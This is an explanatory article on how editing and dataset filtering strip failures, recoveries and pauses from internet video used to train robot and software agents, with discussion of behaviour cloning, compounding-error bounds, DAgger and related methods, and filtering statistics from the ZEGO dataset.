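# Missing failures, recoveries and retries in edited internet video

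## What editing removes, and how agents learn from video

Edited video is footage that someone cut, sped up or selected before publishing, such as tutorials, highlight clips and home makeovers. Developers train robots and software agents on large collections of it because it shows people doing a wide range of tasks and costs far less than recording a robot. Most of it shows the task going well, since people tend to leave out mistakes, pauses and second attempts. Many researchers suspect that agents trained on this video don't learn how to respond when something goes wrong.

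Suppose a woman is fitting a shelf bracket to an old plaster wall. She drills the top hole, taps in a plastic wall plug and drives the screw, but it never tightens because the plaster has crumbled and the plug is spinning in the hole. She feels this after a few turns, backs the screw out and pulls the plug with pliers. She looks at the hole for a while, then tries a fatter plug, which holds. The lower hole turns out to be a few millimetres off, so she stands with the spirit level, deciding whether to redrill or to file the slot in the bracket wider. The job takes forty minutes. The tutorial she publishes lasts ninety seconds and shows only her marking the wall, drilling, inserting the plug, driving the screw and confirming that the bracket is level.

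The full forty minutes, unedited, would be a raw recording. The loose screw is a failure, meaning an attempt, or part of one, that does not achieve its aim. Backing out the screw and fitting the fatter plug form a recovery, which is the set of actions that lead from a failed or off-course state back to one from which the task can continue. Fitting the fatter plug is also a retry, meaning a new attempt at the same step after a failure, with the same method or a different one. A retry can fail again without leading to a recovery, and filing the slot would be a recovery without a retry.

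### Where the missing parts go

Some behaviour is never filmed. *My toxic trait is thinking I'll remember this* (2024), a study of Excel tutorials, draws on 360 viewer comments and interviews with eight creators. Some of the creators rehearsed before recording. One had prepared the data in advance, and a viewer complained that nobody had mentioned the data needed to be in table format.

Creators keep other footage private or remove it after release. One creator sometimes recorded several takes because of slips as small as clicking the wrong tab, and another would take down a published video over a serious error. Creators also cut pauses by hand, both the waits while Excel finished a calculation and the gaps between spoken lines. In one tutorial, the creator edited out the fix for a mistake, which confused a viewer who had expected to learn it. Much of the pressure to cut comes from the platforms,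 since creators believe that recommendation algorithms hold back long videos. A click on the wrong tab might stay in a long YouTube lesson, but a clip of under a minute is too short to include it.

According to YouTube's *Home improvement* (2025), a page about renovation channels, creators often use time-lapses to compress the overhaul of a room into minutes. The spinning plug might still appear for a few frames, but nobody could reconstruct from them what the person did about it.

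After the creator has edited a video, the person who builds the dataset edits it again. *ZEGO* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches the web for egocentric video, which is filmed with a camera worn by the person doing the task (cameras mounted close to the torso are also accepted). The software splits each video at its camera cuts and discards every shot of ten seconds or less. It then removes stretches in which the hands stay still for three seconds or more, or barely move for six. These rules are sensibly meant to remove footage of people holding an object up to the lens, but they would also delete the woman staring at her crumbling hole with the pliers in her hand.

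Robot recordings lose their failures too, through data cleaning rather than video editing. Most come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely to record demonstrations with their actions. *AXIS* (2026), a system for collecting such demonstrations through a web browser, removes the failed ones in its cleaning stage. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data, finds this practice common across the field. The result is success-only data, which is training data that leaves out failed attempts. A successful teleoperated episode usually runs without a break and has every action recorded, so it may still include a fumble that the operator corrected, whereas a tutorial may have had such moments edited out.

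Much internet video is unedited. TechSpot's *YouTube by the numbers* reports that only 38% of videos in a random sample of YouTube showed signs of editing, and that the median video had 41 views. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues developed a way to draw such samples in *Dialing for Videos* (2023), and *Quotidian Web* (2026) argues that people misjudge YouTube by generalising from its popular content. It is unclear how much of this footage is useful, since the typical video lasts 64 seconds and 40% are music tracks with no voice-over. Dataset builders also tend to search by task, which probably brings up more polished videos than a random draw would. Even polished tutorials may include mistakes, though. Felicia Chong, who studied popular beauty tutorials on YouTube, suggests that leaving a mistake in can make a video seem authentic.

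### What exactly disappears

An editor can cut four things from footage of the bracket job: the failed state, the moment of noticing it, the corrective action, and the hesitation before a decision. Any one of them can be cut while the others stay in.

A failed state, such as a loose screw in a crumbling hole, is a situation that an agent might face. If no training footage contains it, the agent has no example of what it looks like or how objects behave in it. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) raises this problem for robot data. Successful demonstrations dominate that data, so the physics of failed contact, such as what happens to a cup when a gripper closes on it off-centre, rarely appears.

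Noticing a problem is harder to film. The woman felt it through the screwdriver, and McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* that internet video carries no explicit record of force or touch. A camera can catch only outward signs, such as her pausing and leaning in. That footage still matters, because an agent that could swap a plug but had no cue to do so would keep driving the screw. Ye and colleagues want future datasets to mark when a failure began and what caused it, separately from the recovery and its outcome, because a label of success or failure records none of this.

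An editor can cut the corrective action, here the work with the pliers and the fatter plug, and still keep the failure. A jump cut from a loose screw to a firm bracket shows that something went wrong and someone fixed it, but not how.

It is less clear whether editing out hesitation loses anything useful. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), which presents a dataset of hesitant movement performed by dancers, treats hesitation as a signal that people use to communicate uncertainty or to negotiate who goes first. If so, cutting a pause removes information. But some pauses are caused by the equipment. In *MoMaGen* (2025), people teleoperating a simulated robot often froze before a grasp because they found depth hard to judge on a screen, and the developers deleted those segments before training. *SCAP* (2026) applies a stricter rule to its robot demonstrations. It drops any moment, anywhere in a demonstration,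 when every joint moves less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper opens or closes by less than 0.1 millimetres. The files keep the original timestamps, so the pauses can still be located.

Deleting pauses can keep an agent from getting stuck if it chooses each movement from the current camera image alone. When the arm waits in a demonstration, the recorded action for that image is to stay put. The demonstrator ends the pause because of a thought, which the image doesn't show. The agent learns to stay put, so the image doesn't change, and the agent stays put again. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes robot arms that never start for this kind of reason.

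### How an agent learns from video

A policy is the learned rule that chooses an agent's next action from what it observes. The most direct way to learn one from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each observed situation. A demonstration is a sequence of triples (o, a, o′), where o is what the agent observes, a is the action it takes, and o′ is what it observes next. Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy π to maximise π(a | o), the probability it assigns to the demonstrator's action, across all the demonstrations, without checking whether the action was a good choice.

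Video shows the observations before and after an action (o and o′) but does not record the action itself (a). A film of a hand turning a screwdriver, for example, contains no joint angles or motor commands. Even if it did, a robot could rarely use the hand's exact motion, because robot bodies differ from human hands, a difference called the embodiment gap.

An inverse dynamics model can supply the missing action labels. It estimates p(a | o, o′), the probability of action a given the frames o and o′ before and after it. Developers train the model on a modest amount of footage recorded together with the actions, use it to label other video, and then train an agent to imitate the labelled actions. The method suits computer screens, where the actions are key presses and mouse movements. However, it assumes that the two frames are one step apart, which is not true across a cut. If one frame shows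 a loose screw and the next a finished bracket, no single action connects them, so any label the model produces is wrong.

McCarthy and colleagues think that, for physical tasks, robot actions generally can't be added to internet video afterwards. Ye and colleagues describe the usual substitutes, which are compact codes for what changed between two frames and reconstructions of the path a hand or an object took. Both need further work to connect them to a particular robot's motors. Teleoperation avoids the problem because it records the commands the robot executed, but every hour of it requires a robot, an operator and someone to put the objects back. Egocentric video is cheaper and far more varied than teleoperation, and it shows hands close up, but the embodiment gap remains.

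Two kinds of model use most of this material. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs motor actions. Developers typically build it on a model already trained on web images and text, then train it mainly on data with actions attached, though human video is a growing part of the mix. A world model predicts the next observation o′, often as video, from the current observation o and an action a, written p(o′ | o, a). Developers can use it to test a robot's movements before the robot makes them. They commonly train it first on ordinary video without actions, then add robot recordings so that it learns which action leads to which change.

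### Learning from a failure without copying it

A policy and a world model should learn different things from the same mistake. A policy cloned from the full forty minutes of the bracket job learns to replace a spinning plug, but it also learns to choose a plug that is too small. An imitator should copy only the part that starts when the person notices the mistake, with the failed state as the situation and the fix as the action.

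A world model does not have this problem. A small plug in a crumbling hole will spin, and a model that predicts outcomes should learn that too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) rely on the same contrast in *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action*: behaviour cloning on a failed robot episode imitates the failure, but the episode still gives a world model valid examples of cause and effect. *WorldGuide* (2026) goes further and holds that a world model needs examples of inexpert attempts to capture the full range of what can happen.

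Models that predict both actions and outcomes can apply this distinction during training. One variant in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) ignores the robot's actions in failed attempts but still learns to predict what happened next. Another option is to keep the poor attempts and give the policy a label marking them as poor. Ye and colleagues see early signs that lower-quality demonstrations can help when paired with a clear enough prompt.

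All this assumes that somebody can say where the mistake began, which is often hard. The woman chose the wrong plug well before the screw came loose, and the choice looked fine at the time. A failed attempt may also contain much worth copying. *Track-and-Complete* (Idrees and Choi, 2026) trains a humanoid robot on a single video of a person failing at a task. The robot imitates the person up to the point of no return, and from there it learns from a reward for reaching the intended outcome.

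Some failures can't be recovered from, so there is no recovery to film. *Learning from Failure* (2026) distinguishes failed states from which a robot could still complete the task from those in which the scene has changed too much. A spinning plug is the first kind, but if the drill had gone through a water pipe, footage of someone changing the plug would not have helped.

### The claim in four links

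The case against edited video is a chain, and each link can break separately:

1. Edited video lacks recoveries.
2. Agents trained on it therefore lack them.
3. These agents then fail once they drift off course.
4. Footage that contains recoveries would fix this.

The first link depends on what is in the footage, which may differ between a ninety-second tutorial and a three-hour recording of somebody playing a game. The second doesn't quite follow, because few agents learn from video alone, and an agent might pick up recoveries from teleoperation, simulation or its own practice. Some failures also look like ordinary starting points. If a robot knocks a cup a few centimetres sideways, the cup is just in a slightly different place, and reaching for it again takes no special training. The spinning plug is different because a normal job never passes through that state.

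The third link rests on two ideas from the study of imitation. Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy's own actions lead it into. Compounding error is the growth of small mistakes as each one takes the policy further from the situations it was trained on. Much of the evidence for this link comes from robot data that includes only successes, so it can show that missing failures do harm, but not that editing internet video caused the loss.

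The fourth link, a claim about remedies, could be false even if the other three hold. Footage of a person recovering still lacks action labels, and a robot with a two-finger gripper may be unable to do what the person did. People and robots also make different mistakes. The remedy may require on-policy data, meaning data from situations the learning agent itself reached, and no archive of human video contains that, even if the footage leaves nothing out.

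## Cars trained on good drivers, and why small errors compound

Engineers ran into the problem of missing recoveries around 1990, with a van that learned to steer from its driver's example. The footage was unedited, but the driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recording never included the view from the edge or the steering needed to return. The cases in this section use similar data, from experts who drove or played well, and none involves edited internet video. They matter because a raw recording can lack recoveries as thoroughly as a tutorial does, and because they led to the mathematics of compounding error.

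### A van that saw only good driving

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1989), Dean Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. The program that drew them put the road at many positions and angles. For each picture, it calculated the steering arc that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. For a van pointing straight down a straight road but one metre right of centre, that is a left-hand arc with a radius of 25 metres. The training set therefore included many off-centre situations, each paired with the steering needed to correct it.

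The drawn roads also took about six hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle bends had trouble with a sharp one on a real road. Pomerleau switched to training the network on a person's driving, which he described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990). Somebody drove the van at about four miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to produce the driver's current steering direction from the current camera image. This was behaviour cloning, and its training data lacked the corrections that the drawn roads had contained. When the network steered by itself, the van would sometimes stray from the centre, and the camera would then show a view that was not in the training data. Pomerleau had warned in 1989 that a network learning from real driving would also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

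One obvious answer is to have the driver swerve on purpose. But the network would then learn to imitate the swerve off the road along with the return, unless somebody switched the learning off for the first half of each manoeuvre. The driver would also have to swerve on many kinds of road, some with traffic on them. (Robotics researchers have since taken up the idea of staging recoveries, in safer places than a road.)

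Pomerleau made the missing views in software instead. The computer shifted and rotated each camera image to create 14 more, showing what the camera would have seen had the van been up to 1.25 metres to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees. For each new image, it changed the driver's steering direction to one that would bring the van to the point the driver had been steering towards. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes a simpler version that left out the rotation and shifted each image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres.

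The driver's real mistakes were bad data in this scheme because no label marked them as mistakes. The computer kept a working set of 200 images and replaced 15 of them in each round of training. In the 1991 version, it dropped the ten that the network already handled best, so that images of a long straight stretch would not displace those of bends. It chose the other five at random, because the driver occasionally steered the wrong way for a moment and those examples would otherwise have accumulated.

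The trained network drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed, on dirt tracks, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time. Neither paper compares driving with and without the altered images, so it is unknown how much the images helped. The reasoning for using them is sound, and roads suit the method unusually well because two numbers, the sideways offset and the heading, describe most of the ways a van can be slightly off course. Geometry can be used to compute what the camera would see from there, if the ground is roughly flat, and how to steer back. By contrast, nobody can compute from footage of a sound wall what a plug spinning in crumbling plaster looks like, or what to do next.

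### Off-centre cameras and invented mistakes

Twenty-five years later, engineers at the chip company NVIDIA used extra cameras for the same purpose. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a much larger network to turn the image from one front-facing camera into a steering command, with the human driver's steering angle as the only training signal. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a review of the project, explains that the engineers fixed cameras to the front of a car at the left, centre and right. The driver again never left the lane, but the left camera showed what the centre camera would see if the car had moved left. The engineers paired that view with a steering angle that would bring the car back to the middle of the lane. They also warped the images to represent shifts in between.

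By 2018 it was clear that more examples of good driving would not solve the problem. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy at Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company. They made the task easier than NVIDIA's by giving the policy a processed picture of the scene instead of raw camera images, and by leaving fine control of the car to a separate program. Even so, behaviour cloning on 30 million examples was not enough for complex driving.

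Bansal and colleagues therefore added artificial mistakes to the training examples. They displaced the car from its recorded path partway through an example and fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Some of these altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, and a policy that copied them would learn to crash. So that the policy could learn from an altered path without imitating all of it, the team added terms to the training objective that penalised undesirable events such as collisions and rewarded progress. Experiments that removed one component at a time supported the use of each, and the finished model drove a real car.

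A robot arm can make the corrections physically. In *MILES* (2024), by Papagiannis and Johns, a person demonstrates a task once, such as turning a key in a lock. The arm then goes to each point along the demonstrated path, moves to a random pose within about 4 centimetres and 4 degrees of it, and returns while recording camera and force-sensor data. After roughly half an hour of this, the trained policy succeeded in an average of 87% of trials across seven tasks, compared with 71% for locating the object and replaying the demonstration. The robot stops collecting data if it disturbs the object, because returning the arm no longer restores the scene. The method therefore teaches the robot to recover from a misplaced arm, but not from knocking over a cup.

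In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) keep the expert in control but add random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration. The machine strays a little, and the expert has to bring it back. The training data pair each situation with the command the expert gave, without the noise. This avoids the problem with deliberate swerving, because the policy is trained to copy the recovery but not the swerve. DART also tunes the noise so that the disturbances are about as large as the trained policy's errors. Papagiannis and Johns still count it among the laborious methods because of the work the expert has to do.

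### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

All these methods assume that a small steering error is dangerous mainly because of what follows it. Ross and Bagnell (2010) formalized this as a theorem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

Suppose a task has T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, with 1 for a thoroughly bad step. The policy's error rate, e, is the average probability that it chooses a different action from the expert's in the situations the expert visits. If the policy were labelling T unrelated photographs, it would make about Te mistakes. Driving is different because each action affects what the camera records next.

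1. Write e₁, e₂ and so on for the error probability at each step, so that they add up to Te. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is still in a situation the expert might have reached, and the error rate measured there applies. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ.
2. After the mistake, the policy may be in a situation that no demonstration contains, where e carries no information about how it will act. At worst every step from t to the end is bad, which makes T − t + 1 bad steps.
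3. Multiplying the chance by the damage and adding up over all steps gives an expected extra cost of at most Σ eₜ(T − t + 1).
4. No mistake can spoil more than T steps, so this sum is at most T × Te, or T²e.

With J for the total expected cost, π for the policy and π* for the expert, the result is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²e.

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in step 3 equals eT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound. It still grows quadratically, so doubling the length of a task can roughly quadruple the total error.

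Suppose a policy makes a mistake once in a thousand steps (e = 0.001) on a task of 100 steps. If it corrects each mistake immediately, a run averages 0.1 bad steps. If each recovery takes five steps, the average is about 0.5. If it never recovers, step t is bad whenever the policy has made at least one mistake by then, which has probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Adding this up over 100 steps gives an average of about 4.9 bad steps. Only about one run in ten contains a mistake, but on average about half the steps in those runs are bad.

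Expected number of bad steps, with one error per thousand steps:

| Length of task | Errors undone at once | Errors undone in five steps | Errors never undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 200 steps | 0.2 | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 steps | 1.0 | 5.0 | 368 |

The policy is equally accurate in every cell of the table. What separates the columns is how soon it gets back on course, which its score on the expert's data does not measure. (In the last row the growth falls short of quadratic, because most runs of 1,000 steps already contain a mistake and a run can't be ruined twice.)

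The bound describes a worst case, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a real example from sequence prediction. Each output depends on the one before, so a single error makes the later outputs wrong until a second error happens to flip them back. With the numbers above, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes. In many tasks, a mistake does less damage. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading T as the length of time over which one mistake can keep doing damage, which may be much shorter than the whole task. That time is short for a car on a wide, empty road and long for one on a cliff path.

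### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

The proof fails at step 2, where the policy leaves the situations it was trained on. Ross and Bagnell's first remedy was to train a separate policy for each step. For example, the policy for step 10 learns from an expert who takes over after the learner has driven for nine steps. Each policy is then used in the kind of situation it was trained for, but a task with thousands of steps would need thousands of policies.

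DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, does the same job with a single policy. Ross and colleagues set it out like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the software records each situation s together with the expert's action π*(s). It trains a first policy on these pairs.
2. The current policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. For every situation the policy reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken there. The software records this action but doesn't carry it out, so the policy goes on making its own choices.
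4. The software adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. It trains a new policy on the whole collection, then returns to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

In an optional variant, the expert controls some steps in early rounds, because a nearly untrained policy may end up in situations that a better one would never reach.

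Behaviour cloning minimises the error rate over the situations the expert reaches. DAgger aims to reduce the error rate over the situations the learner reaches, and the only way to sample those is to let the learner act. The expert then supplies the action for each situation. When a learner drifts towards the kerb, the next dataset contains the view from beside the kerb and the steering the expert would use there.

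With DAgger, the bound becomes J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTe, where e is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, u is small and the added cost grows only in proportion to T. If nobody can correct it, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

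DAgger needs a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT to reach a bound of this kind. It also needs a learning method whose average performance across the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, and there must be a policy that can do well on all the data DAgger gathers. The guarantee then covers at least one of the policies trained along the way, but not necessarily the last one.

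Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a kart can fall off anywhere. A human player supplied the steering, and a linear model learned to predict it from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. With behaviour cloning, the model didn't improve as the player recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. By Bagnell's account, it fell off three or four times per lap. He rules out overfitting, because the model's error on fresh data from the player was close to its training error. He also rules out the model being too simple, because a linear model was adequate for the task. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each with about one lap of labels, the model never fell off.

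Their other game was Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes jumped too late and stayed stuck against the obstacle, because no demonstration had started from there. DAgger's policy got stuck in the same place in early rounds, but the expert then supplied the action it would take there, and the policy learned to get free. This is probably the clearest early demonstration of the second and third links together, because the clone never learned a recovery that was missing from the expert's data, and that ended its run.

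DAgger has also worked outside games. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned to fly between the trees of a dense forest almost as well as its human pilot. Most of its remaining crashes happened when it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. More corrections would not have helped much with these crashes, because the policy had no memory of what it had just passed.

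DAgger demands the expert's time and attention. Its key assumption, according to the lecture slides *Interactive IL*, is that the learner can query the expert at any time and in any state. A planning program can answer such queries, but a person finds it awkward to say how they would steer a car that doesn't respond to their steering. Stanford's *Imitation Learning* (2023), slides from a course on robot learning, lists this as DAgger's main drawback. The slides describe a variant in which the person takes the controls when the policy errs, an idea that many modern methods for correcting robots build on. *Deep AutoRally*, a study of a small off-road racing car, found DAgger better where a control program could act as the expert and the goal was clear. For complex tasks with a human expert, it favoured collecting all the demonstrations beforehand.

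### Whose mistakes are in the footage?

Bagnell concludes that nobody can learn to drive just by watching another person do it. But the people in the kart and van experiments drove well, so those results don't rule out learning from video that includes mistakes. A library of human mistakes, with the recoveries left in, would contain many situations that good drivers never reach. Whether it would help depends on how much those situations overlap with the ones the learner gets into.

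Suppose the library contains every situation the learner reaches, but some appear there only a tenth as often as in the learner's own runs. The learner's error rate in its own situations can then be up to ten times its error rate on the library. In the example of 100 steps, with e = 0.001 on the library and recoveries that take five steps, the bound rises from 0.5 bad steps to 5, which is no better than the result for a policy that never recovers. If the learner reaches a situation that is missing from the library, there is no guarantee.

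A neural network's mistakes can look strange beside a person's. For example, Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back it swerved from side to side, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. People usually swerve because they are tired or distracted, and few do so for ALVINN's reason. Footage of tired drivers would still have helped by showing how to return to the centre, since the view from a van a metre off centre is much the same whatever put it there.

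The case for training on human mistakes seems strongest for tasks that can go wrong in only a few ways. A van mostly drifts left or right. Far more can go wrong in a kitchen, and a two-fingered gripper will drop a wet plate in ways that a hand doesn't. Human footage may still show the aftermath, since a plate on the floor looks the same whoever dropped it. It is less likely to show the half-second when the plate begins to slip and could still be saved.

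### When the worst case applies

For over a decade, many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that behaviour cloning was a poor choice for long tasks. Recent theory is more favourable to it in some settings and much less favourable in others.

The bound holds e fixed while the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, fix the number of demonstrations instead. A longer task gives longer demonstrations, which contain more examples, so e itself should fall. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they show that the clone's shortfall in reward is at most about

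R × log|Π| / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner is choosing between, and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. T doesn't appear. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T and so does the shortfall, but only in proportion.

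The two results are compatible. With n complete demonstrations, the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run is at most about log|Π|/n. That chance is at most Te, so e can shrink as T grows, and one of the two factors of T in the old bound disappears.

Foster and colleagues' result requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly. The learner must use the same policy at every step, or at least a set of policies whose complexity doesn't grow with T. It must also train with the logarithmic loss, a measure of error that penalises a policy heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did.

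Matching an expert exactly is hard for a robot. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that cannot copy the expert everywhere, for instance because a robot sees less than a person or has a different body. Such a learner will make some mistakes, and they argue that it needs to interact with its surroundings to learn well. Nearly all learning from human video fits this description because of the embodiment gap, so the more favourable theorem offers little reassurance.

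A clone can press exactly the right button on a game controller, but continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle or joint position, can take any value in a range, so the clone will nearly always be off by a little. Since nearly every step then contains an error, counting errors is useless, and what matters is how far the deviations grow. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor r and adds an error of 1 millimetre. If r is 0.9, the deviation levels off at 10 millimetres. If r is 1.1, it would reach about 138 metres after 100 steps.

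Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially in this way even in systems that look safe. In their setting, the system is stable, so disturbances die out by themselves, and the expert is smooth and deterministic, so its action changes gradually with the situation and involves no chance. On some such tasks, any smooth, deterministic clone that looks only at the current state can have an error that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds for every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations.

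The demonstrations show the clone what to do on the expert's path, but they contain little about how its action should change a short distance to either side. A clone can fit the path almost perfectly and still enlarge a deviation that the expert would have shrunk, as in the case r = 1.1. ALVINN's shifted images supplied this missing information. The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't predict that every cloned robot's errors will grow this way. It also doesn't cover experts whose demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, or policies that take past observations into account, change abruptly, or act partly at random in a way that depends on the situation.

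*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning for Continuous Control* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) examines two widely used remedies. One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and the whole sequence is carried out before the policy is used again. This prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback, meaning that small deviations fade while a fixed sequence of commands runs. Chunking helps because it gives the policy fewer chances to react wrongly to its own deviations.

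In a simulated task described in Stanford's slides, a pair of robot arms had to grasp an object and hand it over. A policy called ACT succeeded in 86% of trials with chunking and in none without it. The robot in this project runs at 50 commands per second, so with chunks of about 60 commands the policy makes a new decision less than once a second. A ten-second task then contains about eight decisions instead of 500. This makes some recoveries unnecessary, but a robot partway through a chunk can't respond if the object slips, so the recoveries it still needs can be delayed by up to a second or so.

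The other remedy, exploratory data, is for systems that are unstable when left alone but that the expert can keep steady. A car is roughly like this, since it will eventually leave the lane if the wheel is held still. Zhang and colleagues add noise while the expert acts but record the actions the expert intended, much as in DART. If the dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth, the noise spreads the demonstrations far enough around the path for the clone to learn how the expert responds to a deviation, and the clone's errors no longer grow exponentially. The proof requires the expert's action at every disturbed step, which a video of somebody correcting a wobble doesn't record.

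## Web tutorials: how much continuous action survives

Pomerleau's drivers and Ross's players produced unbroken recordings, whereas a web tutorial is a series of shots. A recovery can survive only in a shot long enough to contain it. ZEGO provides the most detailed figures, because Pan and colleagues counted what their software discarded at each stage.

### From 230 million videos to 39,400 hours

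Pan and colleagues searched for about 900,000 phrases in many languages, on subjects like crafts, repairs, cooking and cleaning, and found roughly 230 million candidate videos. They used software to check between 5 and 256 preview images from each video before downloading any in full. They kept a video if at least 16% of the images seemed to show hands at work and more of them looked first-person than third-person. About 4% of the videos passed. Removing duplicates left 6.66 million videos totaling 2.07 million hours.

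The software then processed these videos from start to finish. It split them at the cuts, dropped shots of ten seconds or less, checked for hands once per second and trimmed stretches with little movement. About 314,500 hours remained, or 15%. Finally, an AI model checked a series of frames from each clip. In a sample of 366,554 clips, it rejected about a tenth, mostly because the camera was beside or opposite the worker. The published dataset contains 39,400 hours in 5.1 million clips.

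Most of the drop from 314,500 to 39,400 hours is not rejected footage. The published clips come from a pool of about 43,600 hours that the model had evaluated, and the other 270,000 hours or so lay outside that pool. Pan and colleagues estimate the overall yield at 0.54% by multiplying the survival rates of the three stages. That figure is rough, because the 4% is a share of videos and the other two rates are shares of running time. It is also a poor measure of how much editing removes, because most of the 230 million videos failed for being slideshows, product displays or people talking to the camera, and no editor had cut hands-on work out of those.

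### Fragmentation in a sample of 200 videos

A smaller test separates the effect of cuts from the other losses. Pan and colleagues skipped the preview check and ran 200 random web videos through the later stages.

| What remained | Pieces | Hours | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shots | 44,071 | 117.55 | 100% |
| Shots longer than 10 seconds | 6,155 | 83.97 | 71% |
| Continuous stretches with suitable hands in view | 1,443 | 12.56 | 11% |
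| The same, without still or slow stretches | 1,472 | 10.37 | 9% |

The average shot lasts 9.6 seconds, but few shots are close to that length. About 86% last ten seconds or less. These short shots average roughly three seconds and make up 29% of the running time. The remaining 14% average 49 seconds and make up 71%. The average video in the sample runs 35 minutes and has about 190 short shots and 31 longer ones.

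Cuts therefore removed about 34 hours from this sample, while the check for first-person shots of working hands removed 71. The software rejected long shots that didn't show hands at work or weren't filmed from a first-person position. A tutorial filmed from a tripod across the room would fail this check even if it showed the whole job, including mistakes. In the end, 117 of the 200 videos contributed nothing.

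The final figure of 10.37 hours also depends on the software. Hands often vanish behind a tool or blur when they move fast, so Pan and colleagues combined two hand detectors and allowed for short gaps. One of the detectors alone would have kept only 3.07 hours, and both detectors without the allowance for gaps would have kept 5.79 hours. A better tracker might find more continuous action.

None of this shows how often a cut hides a mistake. In the bracket tutorial, a cut might remove the spinning plug, a phone call or a trip to the shed, or nothing at all if the woman was switching between two cameras. A long shot can also mislead. It may be a second take, recorded after the first went wrong, or it may run at four times normal speed, which none of the filters that Pan and colleagues describe would catch. The sample is good evidence that web video is fragmented, but weak evidence about failures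 and recoveries. Most of the running time is in shots averaging 49 seconds, which is long enough to include at least the shorter failures and recoveries.

Finding out what editors remove would require comparing the raw recording with the published video. The closest thing to this is *TIMELINE-BENCH* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026), a test of AI video editors that contains 56 real editing assignments with about 33 hours of source footage. The finished videos run from 25 to 315 seconds, so together they total less than five hours. One assignment asks for a 60-second commercial from about four hours of footage. In 30 of the 56, the editor has to choose between takes, and some of the rejected takes are presumably failures.

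But these are commercials, dramatic scenes, interviews and travel films, and Gupta and colleagues did not count mistakes in the unused material. There doesn't seem to be a published study that compares raw how-to footage with the final tutorial or counts the errors the editor removed. The interviews with eight Excel creators are still the best evidence on this. ZEGO could support part of such a study, because its files give the source video and the exact start and end of every clip. A researcher could watch what lies between the clips, but not what the creator cut before uploading.

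### The second edit, by the dataset builder

ZEGO's rules on still hands remove pauses even from footage with no cuts in it. The software measures movement relative to the size of the palm, so a hand close to the camera doesn't seem to move more than a distant one. A hand counts as moving if any point on it has shifted by more than a fifth of the palm's size since the previous second, or if its path over a few seconds spans more than half the palm's size. The software removes stretches without such movement once they reach the limits of three or six seconds.

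In the sample, this removed 2.19 of the 12.56 hours, or 17%. Pan and colleagues don't report how much of the removed footage showed someone working out what to do next, rather than displaying an object or pausing at the start or end of an action.

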